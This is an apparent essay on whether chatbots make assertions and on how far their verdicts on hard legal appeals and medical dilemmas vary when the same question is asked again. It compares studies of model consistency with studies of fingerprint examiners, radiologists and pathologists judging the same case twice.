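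A thermometer example shows the reason for that last requirement. Suppose a thermometer had a button for reporting wrong readings, and cleaned and recalibrated itself after enough presses. People would track its accuracy and it would respond to their feedback, but it still seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that the button punishes it. The example may prove less than Butlin and Viebahn want, since a thermometer differs from a chatbot in many other ways.

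Variation in a chatbot's answers makes even its credibility harder to track. A person who uses the chatbot every day can learn that it is often wrong about case law, but a person who asks about a single lawsuit learns nothing about how consistent its answers are.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that present-day models can make assertions, but on moral grounds. In the best cases, he argues, an assertion passes on knowledge because the speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, which is a form of respect. In a cooperative exchange, respect calls for respect in return. People owe no such respect to these models, so he infers that the models can't give it and therefore can't assert. Some philosophers object that an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari replies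 that the computer's announcement may inform them in a different way. We learn the time from a reliable clock, for example, even though a clock asserts nothing.

If models are like clocks, the argument from variance doesn't apply to them, because an instrument can't be sincere or insincere. The variation in their answers would be scatter in an instrument's readings. The sensible complaint would be that someone displayed one reading without its margin of error, and a patient could make it without deciding whether the machine believes anything.

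Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots make assertions leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots defend their claims, give reasons, withdraw mistakes and mostly avoid contradicting themselves from one moment to the next. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She has some of the abilities needed to tell someone about the zoo, but only partly. They call this proto-assertion and put current chatbots in the same broad category, without claiming that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways. A chatbot that gives opposite answers to two clients fits this description. It falls short of a mature speaker on just one of the abilities they list, consistency, and this shows only across conversations.

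### Speaking on someone else's behalf

Even if a model can't assert, somebody might assert through it. Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) treats machine speech as proxy speech, for which law or convention makes someone else responsible. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour, and the request she makes there is his.

Williams and Bayne raise two difficulties. The daughter has an obvious principal, the person on whose behalf she speaks, but an ordinary chatbot conversation doesn't, and no employee of the developer has seen the question or approved the answer. In a 2022 paper, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a clearer case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. Arora's 2024 version of the view similarly makes the designers or deployers of a device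 answerable. These accounts work best where an organisation uses the system in its own name, which leaves out much of what people do with general-purpose chatbots.

The other difficulty, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, concerns how much freedom the proxy has. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on someone else's words, but one who decides what to say on another's behalf is making claims about what that person thinks, and needs the abilities of an ordinary speaker. A chatbot does far more than read out a script, but if it counts as the freer kind of proxy, all the doubts about whether it can assert apply again.

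Varying answers add another problem. Suppose the shopkeeper hears "flour" on 14 mornings and "sugar" on six, though the father always wanted flour. On the six mornings she says "sugar", the girl fails to deliver his request. With the Colorado question, there is no settled message to get wrong, because the developer has no opinion about the statute. If the developer endorses every output in advance, it endorses both conclusions. Marsili notes that a person who asserts something arguably shouldn't flatly contradict it later, so a developer that spoke through its model would break that rule whenever two clients got opposite answers.

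Garcia-Godinez (2026), writing about responsibility between principals and proxies, gives the example of a foreperson who delivers a jury's verdict. The foreperson reports a decision the jury has already made, whereas a model's "verdict" doesn't exist until the model produces it.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the proxy view can't close the responsibility gap. Assertions, promises and orders create commitments to particular people, and someone has to hold those commitments. The paper finds that the chatbot itself is the best candidate, which creates a dilemma. One way out is to say that such machines don't really speak.

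A professional who adopts a model's answer becomes the person responsible for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A doctor who reads a model's assessment, agrees with it and gives it to the patient as her own has accepted that responsibility, and the patient knows whom to hold responsible if it is wrong.

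But accepting responsibility for an answer doesn't by itself remove the effect of chance. Two contradictory AI drafts can both be free of errors, so a lawyer who checks only for errors would sign and send the client whichever one the AI happened to produce. The signed opinion is the lawyer's considered opinion only if the lawyer would have rejected the opposite draft.

The philosophical views differ on what has happened when two clients receive opposite answers. The table includes Fintan Mallory's fictionalism, the view that talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe with a fictional character. Williams and Bayne discuss and reject it.

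| View | Who is committed | What a contradictory answer amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation is a speaker | The conversation, while it lasts | Two speakers disagree |
| Williams and Bayne | The chatbot, in part | An immature speaker contradicts itself |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Nobody, unless a person uses the output as a proxy | Two outputs conflict, and no assertion does |
| Mallory | Nobody | The game has an inconsistent character |
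| Nickel; Green and Michel; Arora | The person or organisation behind the system, if there is one | That party contradicts itself |
| Sparrow and Flenady | Whoever accepts responsibility | The person who adopts one answer must explain why |

The views that name a person or an organisation are the most useful to a client with a lawsuit, since only they identify someone who can be asked for an explanation or compensation. But they may not be true of every conversation. When someone asks a general chatbot a legal question, there may be nobody who has accepted responsibility for the answer. One response is to stop looking for a speaker and require a publicly checkable certificate for each verdict a machine states.

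### Whether honesty includes consistency

Developers and researchers have had to define honesty for models before philosophers agreed on the question. BeHonest, a benchmark that Steffi Chern and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether models recognised the limits of their knowledge, avoided deceit and answered consistently. The models it tested have since been replaced, but its definition is still interesting because it treats consistency as part of honesty.

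Defining honesty to include consistency is debatable. A witness can repeat the same false story 20 times, and an honest witness with a poor memory can change their account. If consistency counted as honesty, a provider could make a model more honest by fixing its random seed. The better argument for including consistency rests on a speaker's commitment to what they say. A speaker who knows they have told one client that the State should prevail and another, on the same facts, that it shouldn't can't honestly present either answer as settled. Even then, the dishonesty lies in hiding the conflict, and disclosing it to both clients would fix that without making the answers agree.

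The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 takes roughly this position. Its list of honesty qualities includes calibration, which requires Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, but does not include giving the same answer twice. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, and not to requested persuasive essays, for example. The constitution assumes that many of a model's answers are sincere assertions, which the argument from variance calls into question.

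OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. A 14-to-6 split would meet that condition for someone deciding whether to pay for an appeal. The Model Spec also ranks outcomes, from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong one at the bottom. That ranking helps little when competent judges disagree, because there may be no agreed right answer.

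Both documents require the confidence a sentence expresses to match some confidence in the model, so a sampled answer again requires a choice between 98%, 2% and 70%. An answer that expressed the 98% confidence reached in its own analysis would be calibrated to the conversation but badly misleading about the model. Professional advice seems to call for the 70%, because the client wants to know how far to rely on the source, which will still be there after the conversation ends.

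An honest model also can't just attach the 70% to a flat verdict. "The State should prevail, but I might say the opposite if you asked again" sounds almost as odd as Moore's sentence about the rain. Mandelkern and Dorst give a similar example, "John'll bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will." They don't think the oddness proves a strict rule for assertion, but it does suggest that a model has to change the claim itself to disclose its doubt. "The State has the better of a close case" expresses that doubt without sounding odd.

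### Models and Moore's paradox

Researchers can test whether models register the link between asserting and believing. In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on sentences about a woman called Robin. Each of 200 simple claims appeared in a Moorean version ("the side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a harmless version ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). The models had to judge whether what Robin said made sense.

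Overall, the models placed the Moorean sentences between the harmless sentences and the contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. When Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added her own comment, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points. So most of the models responded to whether Robin was asserting the first half or only reading it aloud.

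Zheng and colleagues then asked what the models thought Robin could say in different situations. In one, engineering evidence shows that a glass skywalk is safe, but she doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models rated "the skywalk is not safe" as something she might say, which fits a rule of asserting what you believe even against your evidence. Professional ethics requires more than that, because a structural engineer who reported a private fear and ignored the inspection results would follow this rule but give an opinion with no basis in inquiry.

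The models were less coherent when they interpreted Robin's words. When asked which situations she could be in if she said her Moorean sentence, they often included ones in which, by their own earlier ratings, she would never have said it. With reasoning on, they included 27% to 58% of the situations their ratings had ruled out, depending on the model family, and reasoning made this mismatch more common in every family. The written reasoning suggests a cause, since more than 89% of the traces from the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't work it out from what a speaker would need to believe.

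The experiment is about Robin's assertions, not the models' own, so it can't show whether a model believes what it tells a client. It does weaken the inference that if a chatbot explains the rules of sincere speech correctly, its own verdicts follow them. The chatbot may be repeating what philosophers have written about those rules, so its explanation is poor evidence. Zheng and colleagues relied on the models' ratings partly because, when a model reasons first, the probability of its final answer reflects the one trace it happened to sample. They don't treat that probability as the model's judgment.

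## Experiments that repeat legal and medical questions

Researchers have counted how often models give different verdicts when asked the same question again, using appeals that divided the judges and medical dilemmas that divide doctors. The verdicts often changed on the legal questions but rarely on the medical ones, so the results seem at first to conflict.

### Five hundred appeals that divided the judges

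The Colorado question is one of 500 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme released in January 2025. Each question came from a case in which one of the three appeal judges had dissented, so it drew on two well-argued opinions that reached opposite results. The researchers left out very short decisions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also left out federal lawsuits based on state law, because the law differs from state to state.

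OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It was instructed to make the two sides equally strong, to give no hint of who had won, and to change the names, since the models under test had almost certainly seen the original decisions during training. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 every question 20 times at temperature 0. Each model wrote out its analysis and then, in response to a follow-up request, named the party that should prevail.

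| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Average conflict rate (possible range) | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 1–5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 4–22% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 5–25% | 46.4% |

The study counts a question as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs, so a 19–1 split counts as much as a 10–10 split. The percentages in the second column therefore overstate how often two clients would get opposite advice. The third column gives a range for that rate, calculated from the counts. If every unstable question had split 19 to 1, two clients would have a 9.5% chance of getting opposite answers to each one, and if every one had split 10 to 10, the chance would be 50%. Averaging over all 500 questions gives the two ends of the range. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions just short of full stability,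 so their actual rates must be below the top of their ranges.

The conflicting answers seem to come from standards that leave room for judgment. On the Colorado question, the models had to decide whether the restriction on speech was no more extensive than necessary. They found that it met this condition when they upheld the statute and that it didn't when they ruled for the other side.

The questions also had a small effect on stability. If the models had been unstable independently of each other, all three would have been unstable on about 12 questions. They were all unstable on 24, ten of them on criminal matters and the rest spread over areas from bankruptcy to immigration. The correlation between any two models' stability was only 0.12 to 0.18. Longer questions made Gemini slightly less stable and had no clear effect on the others, so a lawyer couldn't have told from reading a question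 whether a particular model would be unstable on it.

Switching models could change the answer more often than asking the same model again. Claude and GPT-4o reached different conclusions in about 21% of paired answers, while two answers from Claude would conflict at most about 5% of the time. A client who got the same answer from Claude every time could still have got the opposite answer from GPT-4o.

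Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also compared the models' conclusions with the courts' decisions. They report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with a margin of error just under one percentage point. That margin holds only if a model's 10,000 answers are independent, and they aren't. Claude gave 20 identical conclusions on almost 90% of the questions, so its 10,000 answers carry little more information than 500 would. With 500 independent answers the margin is about 4.4 points, and no model was that far from 50%. The study therefore gives no firm evidence that any of the three could predict court decisions better than chance, or that Claude's consistency made it more accurate.

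The researchers tested o1 separately because its temperature is fixed at 1. It gave conflicting answers on 14 of 50 questions (28%, plus or minus 12 percentage points). They estimated a 96% probability that o1 is more stable than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o ran at temperature 0. o1 may be more stable because it reasons at length before it answers, but they couldn't test this because the model is closed.

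### Newer models and changing ones

Those four models date from 2024, so their percentages may not hold for the models lawyers use now. Later tests examine related questions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) had small open-weight models decide cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording a question without changing its facts or the legal authority altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model, which is only four to seven of the roughly 30 cases each model decided. Rewording also changes the probabilities the model samples from, so this test doesn't measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. It may be closer to real life, though, since two clients with the same problem won't describe it in the same words.

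Temperature 0 still doesn't guarantee repeatable verdicts, even with a later and stronger model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test outside law and medicine, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two other models had answered a prompt better. It judged each of 50 pairs of answers ten times, with identical input. It returned the same verdict every time on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, two runs on the same pair disagreed about 32% of the time. The overall winner across the 50 pairs was the same in all ten runs. A developer who checks only the overall result would therefore miss the instability, which matters to a client who depends on a single verdict about one lawsuit.

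A model's answers can also change from one month to the next. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well models apply rules whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. One set of 68 scenarios uses an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. Unlike the appeals, each of these scenarios has a right answer.

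In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 correctly. In April, with the same prompt, test software and model name, it answered 67 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 over the same weeks. On a set of 58 scenarios about construction insurance, GPT-5.4 went from 56 correct to all 58. No new version was announced.

A difference of two scenarios could easily be chance, but the change in Opus is hard to explain by chance. In March, Opus got seven scenarios wrong, and when Simpson and colleagues ran each of them ten times, all 70 answers were wrong. By April, it was getting at least six of the seven right.

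The cause of the change is uncertain. The study comes from Aethis, a company that sells a rule engine as the stable alternative to language models, so it has an interest in showing that they drift. Aethis has also withdrawn one earlier result that it couldn't reproduce, and corrected another after finding that its own software had cut some of a model's answers short. The provider's default settings, rather than the model itself, may have changed between March and April. Either way, a law firm that had approved the model on its March results would have been using a different system in April without being told, so any measurement of stability needs a date as well as a model name.

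### Dilemmas that divide physicians

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment in medicine, reported in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, and put the same questions to doctors. Their benchmark, VALUEPRISM, contains 50 cases in which two recommendations are both medically reasonable and the choice depends on how one weighs four values of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, acting for the patient's good, avoiding harm, and fairness to others.

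In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive intensive care, perhaps with severe lasting impairment. Her parents want every treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are out of proportion. The options are to insert a new line and continue intensive care, or to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited 24 of the remaining 50.

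In January 2026, 12 models from 12 companies answered each case ten times at temperature 1, in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient. Twenty-five US physicians each made one choice per case without seeing one another's answers.

Each model usually gave the same answer when asked about a case repeatedly. Eleven of the 12 had a median entropy of zero, meaning that all ten answers agreed on at least half of the cases. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, gave the same answer all ten times on at least three-quarters of the cases. The physicians were often divided. Their median entropy was 0.855, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians.

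Chandak and colleagues also asked whether a model's answers varied more on the cases that divided physicians more. They compared the two rankings of the cases using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged −0.005 across the 12 models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. With 50 cases, unrelated rankings would usually produce values between about −0.28 and 0.28, so these results are close to what chance would give.

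The instruction to choose doesn't seem to cause this steadiness. When the researchers removed it from the prompt for ten of the models, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the two options, and the median entropy stayed at zero. Wording also had little effect. Three models changed their majority recommendation in 3% of trials when the researchers reran the same case, and in less than 9% when they paraphrased the morally important sentences.

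Reversing the meaning of such a sentence, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, raised the rate to 23%. Chandak and colleagues take the increase as evidence that the models respond to substance. That is fair, but the advice stayed the same in about three-quarters of the trials. One sentence needn't outweigh all the others, though some of the consistency may come from a leaning that the details of a case don't easily change.

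The models leaned toward different values. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each decision-maker gave to each value. The pooled physicians gave 44% of the weight to respect for the patient's wishes, while four models, including GPT-5.2, gave it between 6% and 13%. A patient who repeatedly asked one of those models would keep getting advice that put less weight on patients' wishes than most of the panel did.

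The written answers were more balanced than the verdicts. On average they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally, before choosing one option. This partly provides the disclosure that professional rules call for. But a patient who reads that her wishes count in favour of the other treatment hasn't learned that a third of doctors would recommend it.

The researchers repeated the test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. At least nine of its ten answers agreed on 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. The two models' majority recommendations differed on six cases, although each model's answers to those cases may have looked consistent.

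### Preventive care and everyday health questions

A larger group of physicians shows a similar pattern on a more routine task. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) reused a 2017 survey in which 137 primary-care physicians rated how likely they were to raise various preventive services with two hypothetical patients. In one version the doctor had a 40-minute visit, and in the other only five spare minutes. Seven models, most of them small and from 2025, took the same survey 137 times, each time as a different invented physician with a stated age, sex, experience and type of practice.

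The models matched physicians 94% of the time when physicians largely agreed about a service, but only 21% of the time when between a quarter and three-quarters of physicians would have raised it. For advice on diet, exercise and weight, 38% of the physicians' ratings favoured raising the subject in a short visit, compared with 8.8% of the models' ratings.

Avnat and colleagues changed the invented physician in each question. That should have added variation, but the models' ratings still varied much less than the doctors'. For the first patient's long visit, the typical standard deviation on the five-point scale was 0.40 for the models and 0.77 for the physicians. In the harder situation, with five minutes to spare, it rose to 0.55 for the models and 1.39 for the physicians.

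Neither study shows what people see when they type a health question into a chatbot. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the programming interface (API) that developers and most researchers use. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and submitted each one three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API, for both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They later added ChatGPT Health, a version for personal health questions.

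The overlap between two answers is the number of items that both mention divided by the number that either mentions. If each answer mentions five clinical concepts, such as a diagnosis or a test, and four are the same, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Two GPT-5.3 answers obtained through the same route overlapped by about 65%. When one came from ChatGPT and the other from the API, the overlap fell to 61.5%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 62% and 59%. Most of the difference between two answers therefore appears when someone asks again through the same route, and changing the route adds a little more.

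The sources varied far more than the advice. GPT-5.4 could search the web, and two of its answers to the same question through the same route shared only 17% to 18% of their cited pages. If a doctor gave the same opinion twice but cited mostly different literature each time, a colleague would wonder how much the opinion depended on the literature.

The route also affected how often answers included a statement of the model's limits. Through the API, 42% of GPT-5.4's answers had at least one sentence about what the model couldn't do, compared with 25% in ChatGPT and under 1% in ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5.3. Pu and colleagues counted only the phrases "I can't" and "I cannot", so they would have missed other hedges. They also didn't score each answer's main recommendation, so their results don't show how often verdicts flipped. The results do weaken any inference from API tests, including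 VALUEPRISM, to people who use the consumer product.

### Answers that are steady and wrong

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) shows that a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. Five small models answered 600 medical questions at temperature 0, each in five different wordings. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent, with 85% to 89% of its answers matching its most common answer to the same question, but it was right on only 33% to 44% of the questions. Meta's Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 77% to 81%, but more accurate, at 49% to 65%. Gemma gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings on 77 of 200 questions from the US medical licensing examination.

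A model that chose option B for every question would be perfectly consistent but, with four options, right about a quarter of the time. Hariprasad measured consistency across different wordings of a question, not across identical requests, and the models tested are far weaker than those hospitals would be likely to buy. The exact numbers therefore matter less than the finding that a model can be consistent without being accurate.

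Claude Opus 4.6 was also consistently wrong on the spacecraft statute, giving 70 wrong answers out of 70. Taking the majority of several answers, a common remedy for variation, would have confirmed every mistake. Under the original prompt, the model's consistent errors were all wrongful rejections. When Simpson and colleagues rewrote the prompt to warn about exceptions, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 applicants who didn't qualify.

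Hard appeals and VALUEPRISM dilemmas have no agreed right answer. A model that answers one the same way every time may have weighed the case well or may have a fixed leaning, and a reader can judge which only from the reasons in the text.

### How much a run of identical answers can prove

Suppose that a model reaches the less common conclusion with probability *q*. The chance that *n* answers in a row all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, an unbroken run would be surprising, so the largest value of *q* that fits comfortably with the run is

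*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a one-sided 95% bound. For ten identical answers it is 26%, and for 20 it is 14%.

| Identical answers in a row | Other conclusion could still have a share of up to | Conflict rate could still be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 24% |
| 59 | 5% | 9% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

A careful client might ask an AI the same question three times, but three matching answers are very weak evidence that it answers consistently. The repeated conclusion could even be the less common one. Someone would need 59 identical answers in a row to be confident that the other conclusion turns up less than 5% of the time.

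These limits apply to each question separately, but a large set of questions allows a stronger conclusion about the set as a whole. If a model reached the other conclusion 26% of the time on every VALUEPRISM case, its ten answers would all agree on only two or three of the 50. Six models were unanimous on at least three-quarters of the cases, which is roughly what a 3% rate on every case would produce. Those models were steady on most of the dilemmas, but the experiment can't show that they were steady on any particular one. A family deciding about the premature baby couldn't conclude from ten matching answers that an eleventh would match.

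The same reasoning applies to the legal percentages. Some of the questions on which a model gave 20 identical answers would have produced at least one different answer if it had answered 40 times, so 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% are minimum figures for those models under those conditions.

Pooling answers from different questions can also mislead. Simpson and colleagues calculated from Opus's 70 wrong answers that it had at most a 4.2% chance of being right on any one attempt, but this assumes the chance was the same in all seven scenarios. Each scenario had only ten attempts, so the upper bound for any single scenario is again 26%.

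### What forced choices leave out

The legal and medical experiments both reduced pages of reasoning to one of two options. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme followed up by asking which party should prevail, so "the State, by a hair" and "plainly the State" counted as the same conclusion. Chandak and colleagues had a second model extract the recommendation from each answer and record even a tentative leaning as a choice. Neither method recorded the strength of the recommendation, which a lawyer or doctor would regard as part of the opinion.

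This can distort the count in either direction. A model that described the case as "too close to call" every time could look completely unstable if it had to name a winner. Another model might recommend comfort care for the baby in all ten answers, calling it "clearly right" in five and "marginally better" in the other five. The count would show perfect agreement even though the families would have received quite different advice. Neither experiment can show how common such cases are.

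The way of asking can also change the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts described on Reddit. On 1,200 selected versions of these stories, they varied only the format, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by letting the model reply freely without instructions. The structured formats agreed on 67.6% of verdicts, but only 35.7% stayed the same across all three formats. Some of that gap comes from the free replies, which could decline to blame anybody and which another model had to sort into categories. Still, a stability figure from a forced-choice test may not carry over to a conversation in which a client describes a problem.

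Real consultations also allow questions. VALUEPRISM uses cases written so that nobody can defer the decision, look for a third option or ask the family for more information. This makes the choices comparable but removes much of what doctors do when a case is hard.

### Comparing one model with 25 doctors

The entropy of zero for a model and 0.855 for the physicians are not directly comparable, because the model's figure comes from one system answering ten times and the physicians' figure comes from 25 people answering once each. A fairer comparison for the model would be one doctor who judges the same case ten times without remembering the earlier answers. That doctor's answers would probably vary less than a panel's, though studies have found that professionals who judge the same case twice do contradict themselves.

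The counterpart to a panel of doctors is a group of different models, and Chandak and colleagues found that such a group disagreed about values roughly as much as the doctors did. They measured how far apart the members of each group were in the weight they gave to the four values. The average distance was 0.100 among the 12 models, which came from different companies, and 0.114 among the 25 physicians, a difference well within the margin of error. However, a patient normally consults only one model, and that model tends to repeat its own answers.

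The comparison of individual cases is also limited, because a rank correlation needs variation on both sides and the models' answers didn't vary on most cases. Ten answers can reveal only large differences in a model's uncertainty. The dilemmas were also all hard by design, so the experiment couldn't show whether models' answers vary more on a disputed case than on one with an obvious answer. It does show that a model's repeated answers won't distinguish a dilemma that splits doctors 13 to 12 from one that splits them 22 to 3.

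### Verdict flips and unwavering answers

Some models often reversed themselves on hard legal questions, while models answered consistently on medical questions that divided doctors. Temperature can't explain the contrast, because the legal models ran at temperature 0 and the medical models at 1, which should have made the medical answers more varied. The medical models were more than a year newer, and the legal questions presented the two sides as equally strong. Either difference might have contributed.

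Much of the contrast also comes from how the two studies report their results. A median entropy of zero requires identical answers on only half of the questions. GPT-4o gave 20 identical answers on 57% of the legal questions, so its median entropy was also zero, as was Claude's. Gemini fell short by a handful of questions. Its median would probably have been zero with ten answers per question instead of 20, since half of the possible sets of ten drawn from a 19–1 split are unanimous. Claude and Gemini differ on the same legal questions at least as much as the two fields differ from each other.

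All 500 appeals in the legal study had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude reached the same conclusion every time on 89% of them. Like the medical models, it often answered consistently where professionals disagreed. The study included no unanimous decisions, so it can't show whether models are more consistent on those.

Repeating a question can therefore reveal a verdict that varies by chance, as when GPT-4o split 12 to 8 on the Colorado statute, but not one that takes the same side of a professional dispute every time. If a hospital let its system state a recommendation without qualification whenever ten answers agreed, the system could recommend removing the baby's breathing tube, or continuing treatment, without mentioning that doctors disagree on the question. An experienced colleague would notice that the opposing argument was missing, but the repeated answers wouldn't reveal it.

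Variation between identical requests can indicate how much a model's answer depends on the way a case is described. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to judge the same Reddit story again, the verdict changed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Small edits, such as removing one sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than repetition alone might produce. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The stories on which a model's repeated answers varied most were also the ones on which edits and retellings changed its verdict most often, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71. So if a model changes sides when a lawyer repeats the same question, its conclusion is also likely to depend on how the client tells the story.

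## Studies of professionals judging the same case twice

Professional rules assume that an expert who has weighed a case has one opinion of it. Researchers test this by showing the same person the same material twice, spaced or disguised so that the person is unlikely to recognise it, and comparing the two answers. The share of answers that change is comparable to a model's conflict rate, which is how often two of its judgments of an identical case disagree.

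Disguising the repeated case matters because experts judge a case differently when they already know something about it. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues of old mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew the later findings.

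### Fingerprint examiners, seven months apart

The most detailed evidence comes from fingerprint examiners. They compare a print from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, with a clean print from a known person. They can decide that the two came from the same finger, decide that they didn't, or reach no conclusion.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. They gave each examiner 25 pairs of prints that he or she had already judged, without mentioning that the pairs were repeats. They had deliberately chosen hard pairs, taking the non-matching ones from difficult comparisons found by searching an FBI database covering more than 58 million people.

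On a random selection of matching pairs, the examiners repeated 236 of their 265 correct identifications, or 89%. Twenty of the other 29 became "no conclusion", and nine became exclusions, meaning the examiner now wrongly said the prints came from different fingers. On non-matching pairs, the examiners repeated 426 of 470 correct exclusions and changed the other 44 to "no conclusion".

Nearly all the changes involved prints that had also divided the examiners. In the first test they had agreed unanimously on whether they could identify 257 of the 389 matching pairs. On retest, at least one examiner changed their mind about only two of those pairs, compared with 44 of the 132 disputed pairs. The examiners could also partly tell which decisions they were likely to change. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69% of those they had rated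 difficult. The models in VALUEPRISM, by contrast, varied no more on the dilemmas that split physicians than on the others.

Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to thresholds. The amount of usable detail in a print varies continuously, but examiners have to choose a category, so they may judge a borderline print differently the second time. Time seems to matter much less. Examiners asked whether a print was good enough to identify anyone gave the same answer 92.2% of the time when the print was repeated within the first test, typically after a week, and 89.7% of the time after seven months. If most of the changes came from slow reconsideration, the gap should be larger.

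### Scans, slides and probabilities

Doctors also contradict themselves, and how often depends heavily on the task. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 lung scans twice and classified every scan as normal or abnormal. The most consistent radiologist changed the classification of 11 scans (17%), and the least consistent changed 21 (32%).

Pathologists were more consistent when they scored PD-L1 on a numerical scale. PD-L1 is a protein on tumour cells whose level helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored the same 15 samples on two successive days, which gave 4,441 pairs of scores. The two scores fell on opposite sides of the 1% cut-off in 4.1% of pairs and of the 50% cut-off in 8.6%. Some pathologists may have changed a score because of something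 they learned, since this was a training course, and some may have remembered the slides from the day before.

How consistently pathologists judge breast biopsies depends on the diagnosis. According to a summary of earlier research in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who saw the same biopsy again months later agreed with themselves 92% of the time on invasive cancer and 84% on ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. They agreed with themselves only 53% of the time on atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. A woman diagnosed with atypia has a single diagnosis in her file, but the same pathologist had roughly an even chance of giving a different one on another day.

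Professionals who give a probability instead of a verdict can also give different answers to the same case. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe a 1998 experiment by Skånér, Strender and Bring in which 27 general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 written cases. Five cases appeared twice. The two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, 11 to 20 points apart 25% of the time, and further apart 13% of the time. Among tax lawyers, "more likely than not" starts just above 50% and "should" is about 60%, so shifts as large as these doctors' would often change the grade of an opinion.

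Mellers and colleagues call consistency a "silver standard", useful when nobody can establish the right answer. They pair it with discrimination, the ability to give different answers to different cases, because a doctor who put every patient's risk at 40% would always be consistent.

### Magistrates, and the missing study of lawyers

The nearest thing to a study of judges is Dhami's (2001) doctoral thesis on English magistrates, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*. When a court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide whether the defendant is released, released on conditions such as a curfew, or held in custody. Most magistrates are part-time and have no legal qualification, though a few are paid professionals.

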